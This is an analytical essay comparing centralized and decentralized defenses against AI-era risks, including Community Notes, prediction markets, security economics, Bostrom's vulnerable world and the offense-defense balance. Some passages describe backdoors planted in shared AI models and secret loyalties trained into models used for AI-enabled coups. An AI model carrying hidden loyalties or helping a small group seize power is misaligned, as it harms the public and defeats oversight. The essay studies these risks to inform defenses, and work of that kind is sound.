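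So decentralization helped to some extent, since it is harder to stop fifty states from testing than to close one office. But a virus can still enter the country through a state that has stopped testing. Buterin also funds EPIWATCH, which looks for outbreaks in public data such as news reports. Software like this could cover places without laboratories. It would work badly where officials punish doctors for speaking up, as they did in Wuhan, though the sewage there would still contain the virus.

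### How Community Notes chooses a note

Deception is harder to defend against than disease because people disagree about what counts as an attack. Community Notes, on the social network X, is designed so that no single person or group has to decide. Volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

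X has published the method. In its basic form, the software predicts how a person *u* will rate a note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the person rates notes, *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is how well the note's slant matches the person's viewpoint, and *i*ₙ is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The software estimates these numbers from past ratings, without anyone labeling users as left or right. It penalizes large values of *i*ₙ most heavily, so a note gets a high *i*ₙ only when shared viewpoints can't explain its ratings. A note has usually needed an *i*ₙ of at least about 0.4 to be shown.

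Suppose 900 Community Notes raters belong to one camp and 100 to another. In the larger camp, 90% like note A, but only 10% of the smaller camp do, so 82% of all raters like it. Note B appeals to 80% of the larger camp and 70% of the smaller one, or 79% of all raters. A simple vote would choose A, but Community Notes would favor B because both camps like it.

The method produces notes that people on both sides tend to accept. But because it measures agreement, a correct note that one camp refuses to believe may never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the 1.76 million notes written since 2021 had never reached the public. Some of those notes were duplicates or bad, but a system that leaves out so many will miss a lot of falsehoods, particularly about the most divisive subjects.

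The notes that do appear reduce sharing, but they often arrive late. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts happened before the note arrived. Halving the delay might therefore do more good than making the notes more persuasive.

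Coordinated raters can also keep a note from appearing. Truong and colleagues (2025) simulated the system in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* and found that a hostile minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes that it targeted. Any rule that requires broad agreement has this weakness, since a group that can imitate one side of a dispute can withhold that side's approval. Real attackers would first have to build up convincing rating histories, but AI makes it easier to run many accounts that behave like different people.

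In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets outside developers submit notes written by AI, while people still do the rating. This could reduce the delay because software can draft a note within minutes, but it doesn't add raters. If volunteers supply 10,000 ratings a day and each note needs 50, only 200 notes a day can get a verdict, even if AI raises the number submitted from 400 to 4,000. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li et al., 2025), co-written by X staff, warns that AI notes could overwhelm raters and that AI might learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate.

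Community Notes is partly decentralized. Volunteers make the judgments, and outsiders can download the code and data to check the results. This openness allowed Meta to adopt X's method for its own notes in 2025. But X admits the raters, sets the threshold for showing a note and runs the servers, and it could switch the notes off at any time. Users cannot attach a note to a post against X's wishes.

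### Prediction markets as public information

Prediction markets give the public a single number instead of a written note like those on Community Notes. In the 2042 scene, for example, a vulnerable resident takes a market price of 60% as a warning. Because the price is public, an official who dislikes it can't withhold it, as they could a forecast written for the government.

Buterin concedes that prediction markets are often flawed. Their prices compared well with the forecasters on ForecastBench, but *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) reports less favorable results from more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the campaign. Predictions were better than chance in 93% of the markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and only 67% on Polymarket, where traders had bet the most money. The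 sites asked different questions, so these figures don't cleanly rank them, but prices for identical contracts also differed between sites. If the probability of an outbreak is 60% on one site and 45% on another, the resident doesn't know which to believe.

Someone who wants to mislead the public can move the price in a prediction market by placing bets. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and could still see the effect on prices 60 days later. Markets with more traders recovered better. A market on a presidential election is therefore hard to distort for long, but one on disease cases in a medium-sized city may have only a dozen traders. A company that wanted to keep its restaurants full could cheaply push the price down until somebody noticed and bet against it.

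Traders with inside knowledge, by contrast, make the price more accurate. In January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket account made more than $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power, shortly before American forces captured him. Such trades inform the public, but they also reward people for leaking secrets, and an official with a large bet may prefer the outcome that would win the bet.

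Warnings about an outbreak are hard to get right because people react to them. Suppose the chance of a large outbreak is 80% if nobody takes precautions, and falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the prediction market's price. If the price is 80%, people take so much care that the true chance is only 40%. The price matches the true chance only at about 53%. A resident who reads 53% as "probably nothing special" has misunderstood it, because it is the chance of a large outbreak when many people are being careful.

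A market also needs somebody to decide who won. In 2025, Polymarket traders bet well over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit by the end of June. He appeared in a black jacket that many news outlets called a suit. Polymarket leaves such disputes to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who decided that the jacket wasn't a suit. In August, UMA began allowing only people on an approved list to propose answers. The bet in Buterin's scene, on whether a city would have at least 10,000 cases, would probably depend on the health department's count. If the department stopped counting, or a mayor pressured it, there would be no reliable count to settle the bet.

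### Whether moderators always come back

UMA's approved list is a small example of communities developing bureaucracies, a pattern that the legal scholars Grimmelmann and Sobel think is nearly universal. In *No Mods, No Masters*, they argue that people who hope to replace human moderators with fixed rules in software misunderstand what moderators do, which is mostly to settle disputes between users. As a community grows, they argue, it has more disputes than its members can settle informally, and only a bureaucracy can handle that many. They compare the repeated emergence of bureaucracies to the way unrelated animals keep evolving into something like a crab.

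An experiment from 2005 shows what can happen without moderators. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Virtues of Moderation*, recounts how the Los Angeles Times let any reader edit an editorial on the Iraq War. The newspaper opened it on a Friday, and by Sunday vandals had filled it with obscenities and pornography. Wikipedia used the same technology and also let anyone edit, but it had developed ways to deal with abuse.

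The argument is persuasive about large communities where people can harm each other. It is weaker as an objection to d/acc, because d/acc is meant to make disputes rarer, not to settle them all. If a note corrects a misleading post, nobody has to decide whether to delete it. Users who can filter out people they find unpleasant have less reason to demand a ban. Neither tool helps with a credible threat of violence or a stolen photograph, because the victim needs somebody to take the post down. Buterin's essay describes a social network that could penalize users without learning who they are, but somebody would still have to choose whom to penalize.

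A better reply is to accept the bureaucracy and change who controls it. Monteiro (2026) proposes "platform federalism", which divides authority roughly as a federal constitution does. Communities of users would make most decisions about their own members, while the platform would keep specific listed powers and could step in against certain abuses by a community. Users and the platform would agree on this division of powers through collective bargaining, and the law could protect platforms from lawsuits over users' posts only if they have such an arrangement.

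This would not get rid of moderators, and Monteiro doesn't claim it would end the politics of moderation. A community could treat its own minority as badly as any company does, and a legislature would have to pass the law that makes platforms bargain. But a user who lost a dispute in one community could move to another without leaving the platform and everyone on it, which would give moderators a reason to be fair.

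## What each model assumes about defenders

Any plan for withstanding AI depends on people doing their part. Community Notes depends on volunteers to rate notes, and an air filter helps only if a manager buys it and staff leave it running. The 2021 agenda and d/acc depend on different people, as the table shows. The table marks an assumption "stated" if Hendrycks and colleagues or Buterin make it in writing, and "inferred" if their argument needs it but they don't spell it out.

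| | Better tools for leaders | D/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows of the threat | Leaders, once machine learning gathers scattered information for them (stated) | Anyone who looks, thanks to public sensors, markets and open data (stated) |
| Who means well | Leaders, at least enough to want to avoid a disaster (inferred) | Not necessarily the people in charge (stated), but most people who receive the tools (inferred) |
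| Who is competent | Leaders with good advice, and unusually reliable organizations that run dangerous systems (stated) | The designers of the tools, so that users need little skill (partly stated) |
| Who will act without being compelled | Leaders, who use the advice, and others, who carry out their decisions (inferred) | About 60% of the public in an outbreak (stated), and the people who build and fund defenses (inferred) |
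| Who can act fast enough | Leaders in a crisis, if they have the tools (stated), and everyone who must carry out their orders (inferred) | People whose defenses are already in place (stated), provided there was time to build them (inferred) |

The 2021 agenda is more specific about competence when it discusses who will operate AI systems than when it advises political leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues think future AI systems may be operated by "high reliability organizations", like those that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Such organizations have been fairly good at avoiding catastrophes. But their staff practice the same procedures every day, while a cabinet might face a nuclear crisis once in a generation, so we can't infer much from their record about how well a cabinet would do.

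Buterin doesn't have to assume that leaders mean well, but giving everyone tools for defense also gives them to people who mean harm. He can accept this for tools that, as he writes in *d/acc*, are "naturally more effective when used to build and to protect". That description fits air filters, but probably not AI that finds software flaws.

Buterin also needs people to keep building defenses when other work pays better. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that his plan relies on followers to build only technology that meets his criteria and to give social approval to others who do the same, perhaps for generations. Religions, markets and democracy have lasted that long, but few ideas do, and incentives often shape culture. Buterin's proposals for legal liability would supply an incentive, but courts would then be compelling people, which weakens the claim that d/acc can do without compulsion.

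### Three ways to combine efforts

Whether to rely on a center or on many people also depends on how defenders' efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that the protection a community gets is the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer, in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), pointed out that protection can instead depend on whoever contributes least or most. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied this distinction to computer security.

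Varian uses a city under attack to illustrate three ways that protection can depend on defenders' efforts. If all the builders work on the same wall and its strength depends on their combined work, the city's safety depends on total effort. If the wall varies in height, attackers will climb over the lowest part, so safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot. In symbols, if person *i* contributes effort *x*ᵢ, protection depends on the sum of all the *x*ᵢ in the first case, the smallest *x*ᵢ in the second and the largest in the third.

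Containing a dangerous virus in the laboratories that store it is a weakest-link problem, because one leak can start a pandemic. Finding a vaccine is a best-shot problem, because only one has to work. Wearing masks in Buterin's imagined outbreak is closer to a total-effort problem, because each person who wears one reduces the spread a little. AI could make all of these problems more urgent.

Suppose that 100 laboratories store the virus and that each has a 99% chance of containing it for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them contain it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A single central store with a 90% chance would be much safer, even though it is ten times as likely to fail as any one laboratory. The chance that every laboratory succeeds falls below 90% once there are eleven of them. For 100 laboratories to match the central store, each would need a success rate of about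 99.9%.

This result favors a center only because one failure is about as bad as a hundred. With websites, the damage often depends on how many fail. If 100 small sites each have a 99% chance of getting through a year without a break-in, an average of one will fail each year. If they all move to a single host with a 90% chance, and a break-in there exposes every site, the average rises to ten. A government that cares about the total damage should prefer the separate sites, even though at least one of them will be broken into in nearly two years out of three.

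Best-shot problems favor many defenders more clearly. If five independent teams are looking for a vaccine and each has a 30% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. That is better than a single team with a 60% chance, and even three of the weaker teams would do slightly better than the single team, at about 66%.

### When failures coincide

The five teams lose this advantage if they fail for the same reason. Suppose they all use the same AI model to choose which vaccines to test. Half the time, the model's predictions are good enough to give each team a 60% chance of success. The other half of the time, its predictions are wrong and every team fails. Each team still succeeds 30% of the time overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 49%, which is worse than the single team's 60%. Adding more teams that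 use the same model could not raise it above 50%.

Shared software creates this danger on the Ethereum network, where a bug in a popular client could affect most of the computers at once. AI models can create it too, because many developers build on the same few models. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training. A face recognition system with a backdoor might work normally but let in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. A backdoor in a model that many developers build on could spread to all of their products.

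D/acc could easily run into this problem. In Buterin's scene from 2042, a resident with an immune condition has an AI assistant that recommends only the safest restaurants, using data from many thousands of people and devices. Other residents' assistants check the mathematical proofs that the system protects their privacy. Despite the many data sources, if most of the assistants run on the same model, one error could send vulnerable people across the city to unsafe restaurants, and an error in checking the proofs could go unnoticed everywhere.

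People can also fail together because they share a false belief. Every health agency that accepted the World Health Organization's statement in March 2020 that Covid-19 was not airborne made the same mistake, even if it was formally independent. Automated trading systems can fail together by reacting to each other. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and then to the effects of their own trading, wiping out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

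Shared failures can help when every defender must succeed. If the 100 laboratories all use identical equipment that either works everywhere or fails everywhere, and it works 99% of the time, the chance that no virus escapes is 99%, compared with 37% if they failed independently. But a failure would release the virus in 100 places at once. An attacker would also need to find only one weakness, so we shouldn't expect the equipment to keep working 99% of the time once someone is trying to break it.

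### Free riding

Even independent defenders may do too little, because people can free ride, or benefit from protection that others provide. Suppose ten firms use the same free software, and each would lose $100,000 if it had a serious flaw. A month of checking costs $10,000, and after *x* months the chance that a flaw remains is *e*⁻ˣ. A firm that considers only its own interests will pay for about 2.3 months, which reduces the chance to 10%. More checking would cost the firm more than it saves.

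Once one firm has paid for those 2.3 months, no other firm gains by paying for more. But the ten firms together have $1 million at risk, so they would do best to pay for 4.6 months in total, which would reduce the chance to 1%. Their combined cost, including expected losses, would fall from about $123,000 to $56,000.

Varian shows that when security depends on everyone's combined effort, whoever has the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work and everyone else free rides. The work may therefore fall to the wrong party. For example, a bank might check software because it has so much to lose, even if a specialist with less at stake could do it more cheaply.

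Hirshleifer found that people underprovide protection most in best-shot problems and least in weakest-link problems. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern of free riding in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). People guarding part of a levee know that if they walk away, their own houses will flood. Hirshleifer thinks this explains why disasters bring out so much unselfish behavior. Buterin's outbreak probably wouldn't have the same effect, because one person without a mask changes the outcome only slightly. If so, Buterin may be too optimistic about getting 60% of people to follow the advice.

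Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues that free riding can also make a system with more redundancy less reliable. Suppose that an inspector working alone catches 90% of serious problems. If a colleague will check the same thing, both may check less carefully, and each may catch only 60%. Together they would then catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%, which is less than one inspector catches alone.

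### Why the poorest defenders stay exposed

In weakest-link problems, differences between people do more harm than free riding. Varian finds that if everyone has the same costs and benefits, each person chooses the best level of effort for the group, whatever its size. If their costs differ, the group gets only as much protection as the person with the least reason to try chooses to provide. Adding people then makes the system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone with very high costs.

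Helping such a person can pay. Suppose ten companies share a network, so an attacker who breaks into one can reach them all, and each would lose $100,000. The chance of a break-in is *e*⁻ˣ, where *x* is now the months of security work at the least protected company. Nine of the companies pay $10,000 a month for this work, but the tenth has no technical staff and must pay $50,000 a month.

The tenth company stops after about 0.7 months, when the chance of a break-in is 50%. The others stop there too, since extra work on their own computers would achieve nothing. If all ten did about two months of work, the chance would fall to 14%. Each of the other nine would be about $23,000 better off, and the tenth would be about $28,000 worse off. The nine could cover the tenth company's loss for about $3,100 each and still come out about $20,000 ahead.

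However, each of the nine would prefer the other eight to pay, so a central institution has to collect the money, though an industry association might do this as well as a government. The offer also depends on the shared network. If the tenth company had its own network, a break-in there wouldn't harm the others, so they would have no selfish reason to help, and the tenth company's risk would stay at 50%. Owners of small websites are often in this position.

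Courts could push people to do more, but Varian's analysis suggests that the right liability rule depends on how people's efforts combine. When defense depends on total effort, the party who can reduce the risk most cheaply should pay for the harm to everyone else. When it depends on the weakest link, making people pay regardless of how careful they were doesn't work, because a victim who expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. Varian instead recommends a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall short of it pay.

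Buterin proposes liability for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over, but doesn't specify which liability rule he means. A negligence rule seems better suited to his purpose, since attackers look for the least protected machine. It could also set a lower security standard for a village choir than for a bank.

### A hospital, a volunteer and a household

A hospital has good intentions and a strong reason to protect itself. But it may lack competence and speed, because attackers need only one neglected computer, and staff can't install a fix as soon as it comes out if patients are using the equipment. A central team that watched many hospitals could help with both problems. A better forecast for the health minister would help only if the minister used it to pay for something like that team.

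Hospitals can also protect patients by taking them in when another hospital closes. In a region with ten hospitals of 100 beds each, all 90% full, an attack that closes one leaves exactly enough free beds in the other nine for its 90 patients. If two close, 180 patients need beds and only 80 are free. The region can therefore cope with hospitals failing one at a time, but not with a flaw in a shared records system that closes several on the same day.

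Volunteers who maintain widely used software are willing to work without compulsion and are often competent, but they lack time. Writing a fix is close to a best-shot problem, because one good fix can serve every user who installs it, so we should expect a lot of free riding. The PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee, which is consistent with that.

Buterin complains in *d/acc* that quadratic funding favors projects the public can see and gives nothing to the "dependency maintained by a guy in Nebraska", a stock phrase for obscure software that much else relies on. Under another scheme, from the blockchain network Optimism, a smaller group of experts rewards useful work after it is done. This makes popularity matter less but gives an advantage to people who know the experts.

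Liability would probably make the volunteer's situation worse. The maintainer is often the person who could prevent a flaw with the least effort, so Varian's rule for total effort might make them liable for all the damage. In his model, they would respond by working harder, but an unpaid volunteer who received a bill for damages would very likely quit, leaving the software without a maintainer. Users who want the work done will have to pay for it or help with it.

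A household facing fraud is in the hardest position, because criminals design fraud so that the victim won't recognize it. The household also faces a weakest-link problem by itself, since it has to refuse every time. If a family receives ten convincing fraud attempts a year and has a 2% chance of falling for each, its chance of at least one loss is about 18%. If AI lets criminals send 100 equally convincing attempts, that chance rises to 87%. A filter that blocked 90% of them would only bring it back to 18%.

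Varian also models an attacker who weighs costs against gains, which helps explain why fraud may get worse. If the attacker's cost per dollar of possible gain is higher than the defender's cost per dollar at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attempts. If it is lower, the defender has to make the maximum effort. AI could move many households from the first situation to the second by making convincing phone calls cheaper, even if the households don't change.

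Neither model requires ordinary people to become fraud experts. Buterin wants cryptocurrency wallets and browsers to have built-in scam warnings that are on by default. The wallet MetaMask already does this by blocking sites on a list. He acknowledges that this kind of defense is "inherently more collective" because it needs a large group of knowledgeable people to identify the scams. Whoever maintains the list could also block an honest competitor. Letting users ignore the warning would limit that power, but a skilled fraudster will persuade the victim to ignore it.

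It might be better to make companies with more resources responsible. Banks could delay unusual payments, and websites could check who is buying advertisements. *d/acc* cites Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as an example of using the law to encourage such defenses. The family would be safer without having to learn anything, but it would rely on a legislature, a court and a bank.

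### Ostrom's overlapping centers

In all three cases, protection works best when local people and larger institutions share the work. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied such arrangements for decades. She and her colleagues called them polycentric systems, in which many centers make decisions independently but may compete, cooperate or take their disputes to a higher body.

Ostrom's early research compared police forces in American cities. She and her colleagues found no large, centralized department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods. But metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few organizations provided radio communication and laboratory analysis. By analogy, each hospital might keep its own security staff, who know which machines the surgeons need, while a national laboratory studies new attacks for all hospitals.

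Her later work, which Alex Chalmers describes in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, covered shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations allocate the water in each canal and check that their members follow the rules. Disputes between communities go to a water court that has met outside Valencia's cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries. The arrangements that lasted tended to leave decisions to people who used the resource and suffered if they managed it badly. They also had several overlapping ways of enforcing the rules, so if one failed, the others still worked.

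The decentralized model accounts well for who knows about a threat, because people notice problems while doing their ordinary work. It also depends less on any one official's good intentions. If a national agency suppressed a warning, a hospital association or an insurer could still issue it.

Farmers who share a canal can watch each other and punish anyone who takes too much water, because they are neighbors who expect to share it for years. The main difficulty in applying this to AI attackers is that criminals who break into a hospital may live on another continent and never deal with it again. Attacks also move quickly, and a hospital that has lost its records can't wait days for a court to meet.

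Ostrom's approach also fits some problems better than others. She argued that cities, regions and countries should all cut greenhouse gas emissions without waiting for a global treaty. That makes sense because emissions are a total-effort problem, in which every cut helps even if some countries do nothing. The approach is less suited to regulating laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. If 49 states enforce strict rules and one does not, a leak in that state can infect people in all the others.

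### Decentralization within limits

Chalmers uses Ostrom's work to argue for dividing authority over AI. He criticizes activists who want affected communities to govern AI, but some of his criticisms also apply to d/acc. He asks who belongs to the community, what stops an organized minority from taking it over, who will pay for computers, and who will settle disagreements about standards. Buterin has thought about funding more than most, but his tools still need common standards, and a determined minority can manipulate Community Notes.

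Chalmers would instead give decisions to the people with the relevant knowledge, within limits that prevent any one body from controlling a whole area of life. Cancer specialists would have the main say over AI in cancer care, because they learn what works by using it. If a practice used unsafe AI tools, a licensing body could refuse to certify it and an insurer could charge it more. A hospital's buyers could also refuse to purchase such tools. States would handle only the few problems that these bodies can't, such as keeping the parameters of the most powerful models secure and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Doug Belshaw, who summarized the essay in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, calls this "bounded decentralisation" with constitutional guardrails.

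The proposal is attractive because it relies on bodies that mostly exist already, and because an AI company would have to satisfy many of them instead of one regulator. But professionals have their own interests. One commenter on the essay at Cosmos Institute pointed out that taxi drivers might call a technology unsafe when their real concern is losing their jobs. Another doubted that medical boards and insurers would stand up to powerful companies if refusing meant losing referrals or facing retaliation.

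A more basic objection, which Chalmers concedes, is that no arrangement among the users of AI can change the fact that a handful of companies control the most powerful models. Professional bodies can refuse a bad product, but a hospital that needs the best available model to defend its computers may be unable to refuse it. Governments would still be responsible for securing the models and setting the thresholds for danger, so everyone else would still depend on their competence and good intentions.

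## The danger of a single attacker and the danger of a captured government

Arguments about whom to strengthen often depend on which disaster people fear most. Buterin worries both that a lone attacker could kill millions, which is a reason to give governments more power, and that a government could turn on its own people, which is a reason to give it less.

### Nuclear weapons from glass and a battery

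Bostrom (2019) makes the best-known argument for more central power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed physics departments, but people would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out.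 It could have banned glass, but glass is everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, people abandon many cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Even a tiny share of people willing to cause mass destruction would be dangerous. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they easily could, whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000 people.

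### The conditions that make a world vulnerable

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless people move far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. Countries can't reliably solve coordination problems with each other when their vital interests are at stake. People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

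He describes four ways this could happen.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals | Bombs from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops attackers in every country before they act |
| A few powerful states gain from destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | A global body that can enforce disarmament |
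| Many people each do a little damage | Global warming several times worse than ours | A global body that can make every state cut emissions |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution, if everyone who gets the technology is careful |

Bostrom considers gentler remedies and finds most of them weak. Making people less violent, for example, would help little. Suppose 8,000 people would use a new weapon, and the number of attackers it takes to devastate civilization is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Halving that group to 4,000 would cut the risk by only about 8%, because 4,000 attackers would still be far more than enough in most of the dangerous cases.

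That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing by imagining a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

Even small error rates would matter in such a system. If it led police to jail one innocent person in 10,000, that would be 800,000 people, or 100 for each of the 8,000 real attackers. Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept that ratio after attackers had ruined a few great cities. The system might also miss some attackers. If it stopped 99.9% of the 8,000, eight would remain. That would be tolerable if each could destroy one city, but not if each could release a virus that kills billions.

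### What Bostrom concludes

People sometimes read the paper as a recommendation of mass surveillance, but its argument is conditional:

1. Future technology may let a few people or states devastate civilization.
2. If it does, only much stronger policing and global governance would protect against the full range of such dangers.
3. These take years to build, while the time between noticing a danger and needing protection could be days.
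4. So there is some reason to build them before anyone knows whether they will be necessary.

Bostrom calls this a "pro tanto" reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is. He treats that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government, and he names a serious reason against them. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, there might be no other government left to show people a better way.

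The third premise is the most contentious, because without it governments could wait. Bostrom suggests building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but he admits that this creates the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". Several independent parties might have to agree before the system would operate, like the signatures in Buterin's hardware pause. That would protect people only as long as the parties stayed independent, and a president who could appoint all of them could easily get the system switched on.

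The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. It is hard to tell from history whether he is right about technology, because civilization would have survived so far both if no possible invention could destroy it and if a few could but nobody had yet made one.

### Defenses that end a vulnerability

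A supporter of d/acc can accept most of Bostrom's argument and still prefer protective technology, such as air filters, to policing. Bostrom writes that a period of vulnerability ends once people can affordably stop the technology from doing unacceptable damage, and he recommends better air filtration and outbreak monitoring as partial measures. Buterin in effect hopes that enough inventions like these would make the attacks fail, so nobody would need to find the 8,000 people.

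This hope is more realistic for diseases than for bombs. Filters, masks and tests can end an outbreak without preventing every infection, so an attacker might infect a hundred people and still fail to start a pandemic. Defenses against bombs have much less room for failure, since stopping 90% of 8,000 bombs would still leave 800 ruined cities. But given the care home trials, we can't be sure that affordable defenses would be enough even against diseases.

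When no affordable defense is possible, d/acc offers little beyond ways for survivors to manage without long supply chains. Bostrom says that speeding up protective technology can delay the danger but can't remove it if destruction still has the advantage once technology is fully developed. In that case, someone has to stop the attackers, which local defenses such as air filters can't do.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

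AI could give attackers and defenders more of everything, which makes it useful to know whom this would favor. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied the question with simple models. In their model of cyberattacks, a system has *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them and the defenders enough to find *D*, and both search at random. The expected number of flaws that the attacker knows and the defenders don't is

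min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defenders each find one, the attacker knows about an average of 0.9 flaws that the defenders don't. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because the two sides find different flaws, and later helps the defenders, because they have found nearly all of them.

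Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern for invasions. An army that can fortify only half its border leaves a gap for the enemy, but with twice the resources it could close the gap. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany went around it.

This is encouraging for d/acc, since it suggests a dangerous period might end if defenders keep investing. But the cyberattack model assumes no new flaws appear. If both sides double their effort from five to ten while new software raises the number of flaws from ten to twenty, the number of flaws known only to the attacker also doubles, from 2.5 to 5. The model also assumes the attacker can't use a flaw once the defenders have found it, but many servers stayed open to attack after PHP's volunteers published a fix.

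In missile warfare, more investment by both sides probably favors the attacker, no matter how much they have already invested. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 80% of the time, and half the missiles that get through hit the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten. The defenders would catch up only if they could fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way.

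According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, defenders eventually win if fully defending any single point works and they have the resources to do so at every point. They leave biological attacks to later work, but these conditions suggest why such attacks are worrying. A vaccine can work very well against one virus, but an attacker can choose or design another. A filter covers nearly all airborne viruses but stops each of them only some of the time. Meeting both conditions would probably require something like far-UVC lamps that worked much better than anything tested so far.

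A partial improvement in defense may leave countries worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. D/acc might therefore have to shift the balance a long way toward defense before countries became safer from each other. The model doesn't cover a lone attacker, who needs no army and may not care about surviving.

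### Coups that need few people

In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Bostrom notes that at one point they held all three briefcases for launching nuclear weapons. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) share Buterin's worry that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. A developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later uses. Or a small group could keep for itself an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

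The effect on a plotter's chances could be large. If a coup needs 20 commanders and each independently has an 80% chance of going along, the chance that all of them do is about 1%. If AI takes over the work of 15, the chance that the other five go along is about 33%. Real commanders' decisions aren't independent, because they watch each other and tend to join whoever seems to be winning. But it is still easier to persuade five people than 20, and fewer people can leak the plan.

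Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several parts of government rather than one. They also want governments to make rules for their own use of AI. Central institutions that check each other would do nearly all of this work. For example, a legislature that controls the army's budget might keep the army from buying robots that obey only the president.

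### Institutions that stop needing people

A government could also stop serving its people without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "gradual disempowerment". People influence a state by voting, but also because the state needs their taxes, work and military service. If AI supplies these, the state has less reason to look after people, even if nobody in it wishes them harm.

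A strike might put less pressure on a government that doesn't depend on taxing wages. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from those taxes and everyone stops working for a month, it loses about 7% of its annual revenue, enough to make ministers negotiate. If AI companies come to provide most of the revenue and wages only 10%, the same strike costs it less than 1%. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, since several tax their people little and give them little say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if people build them first.

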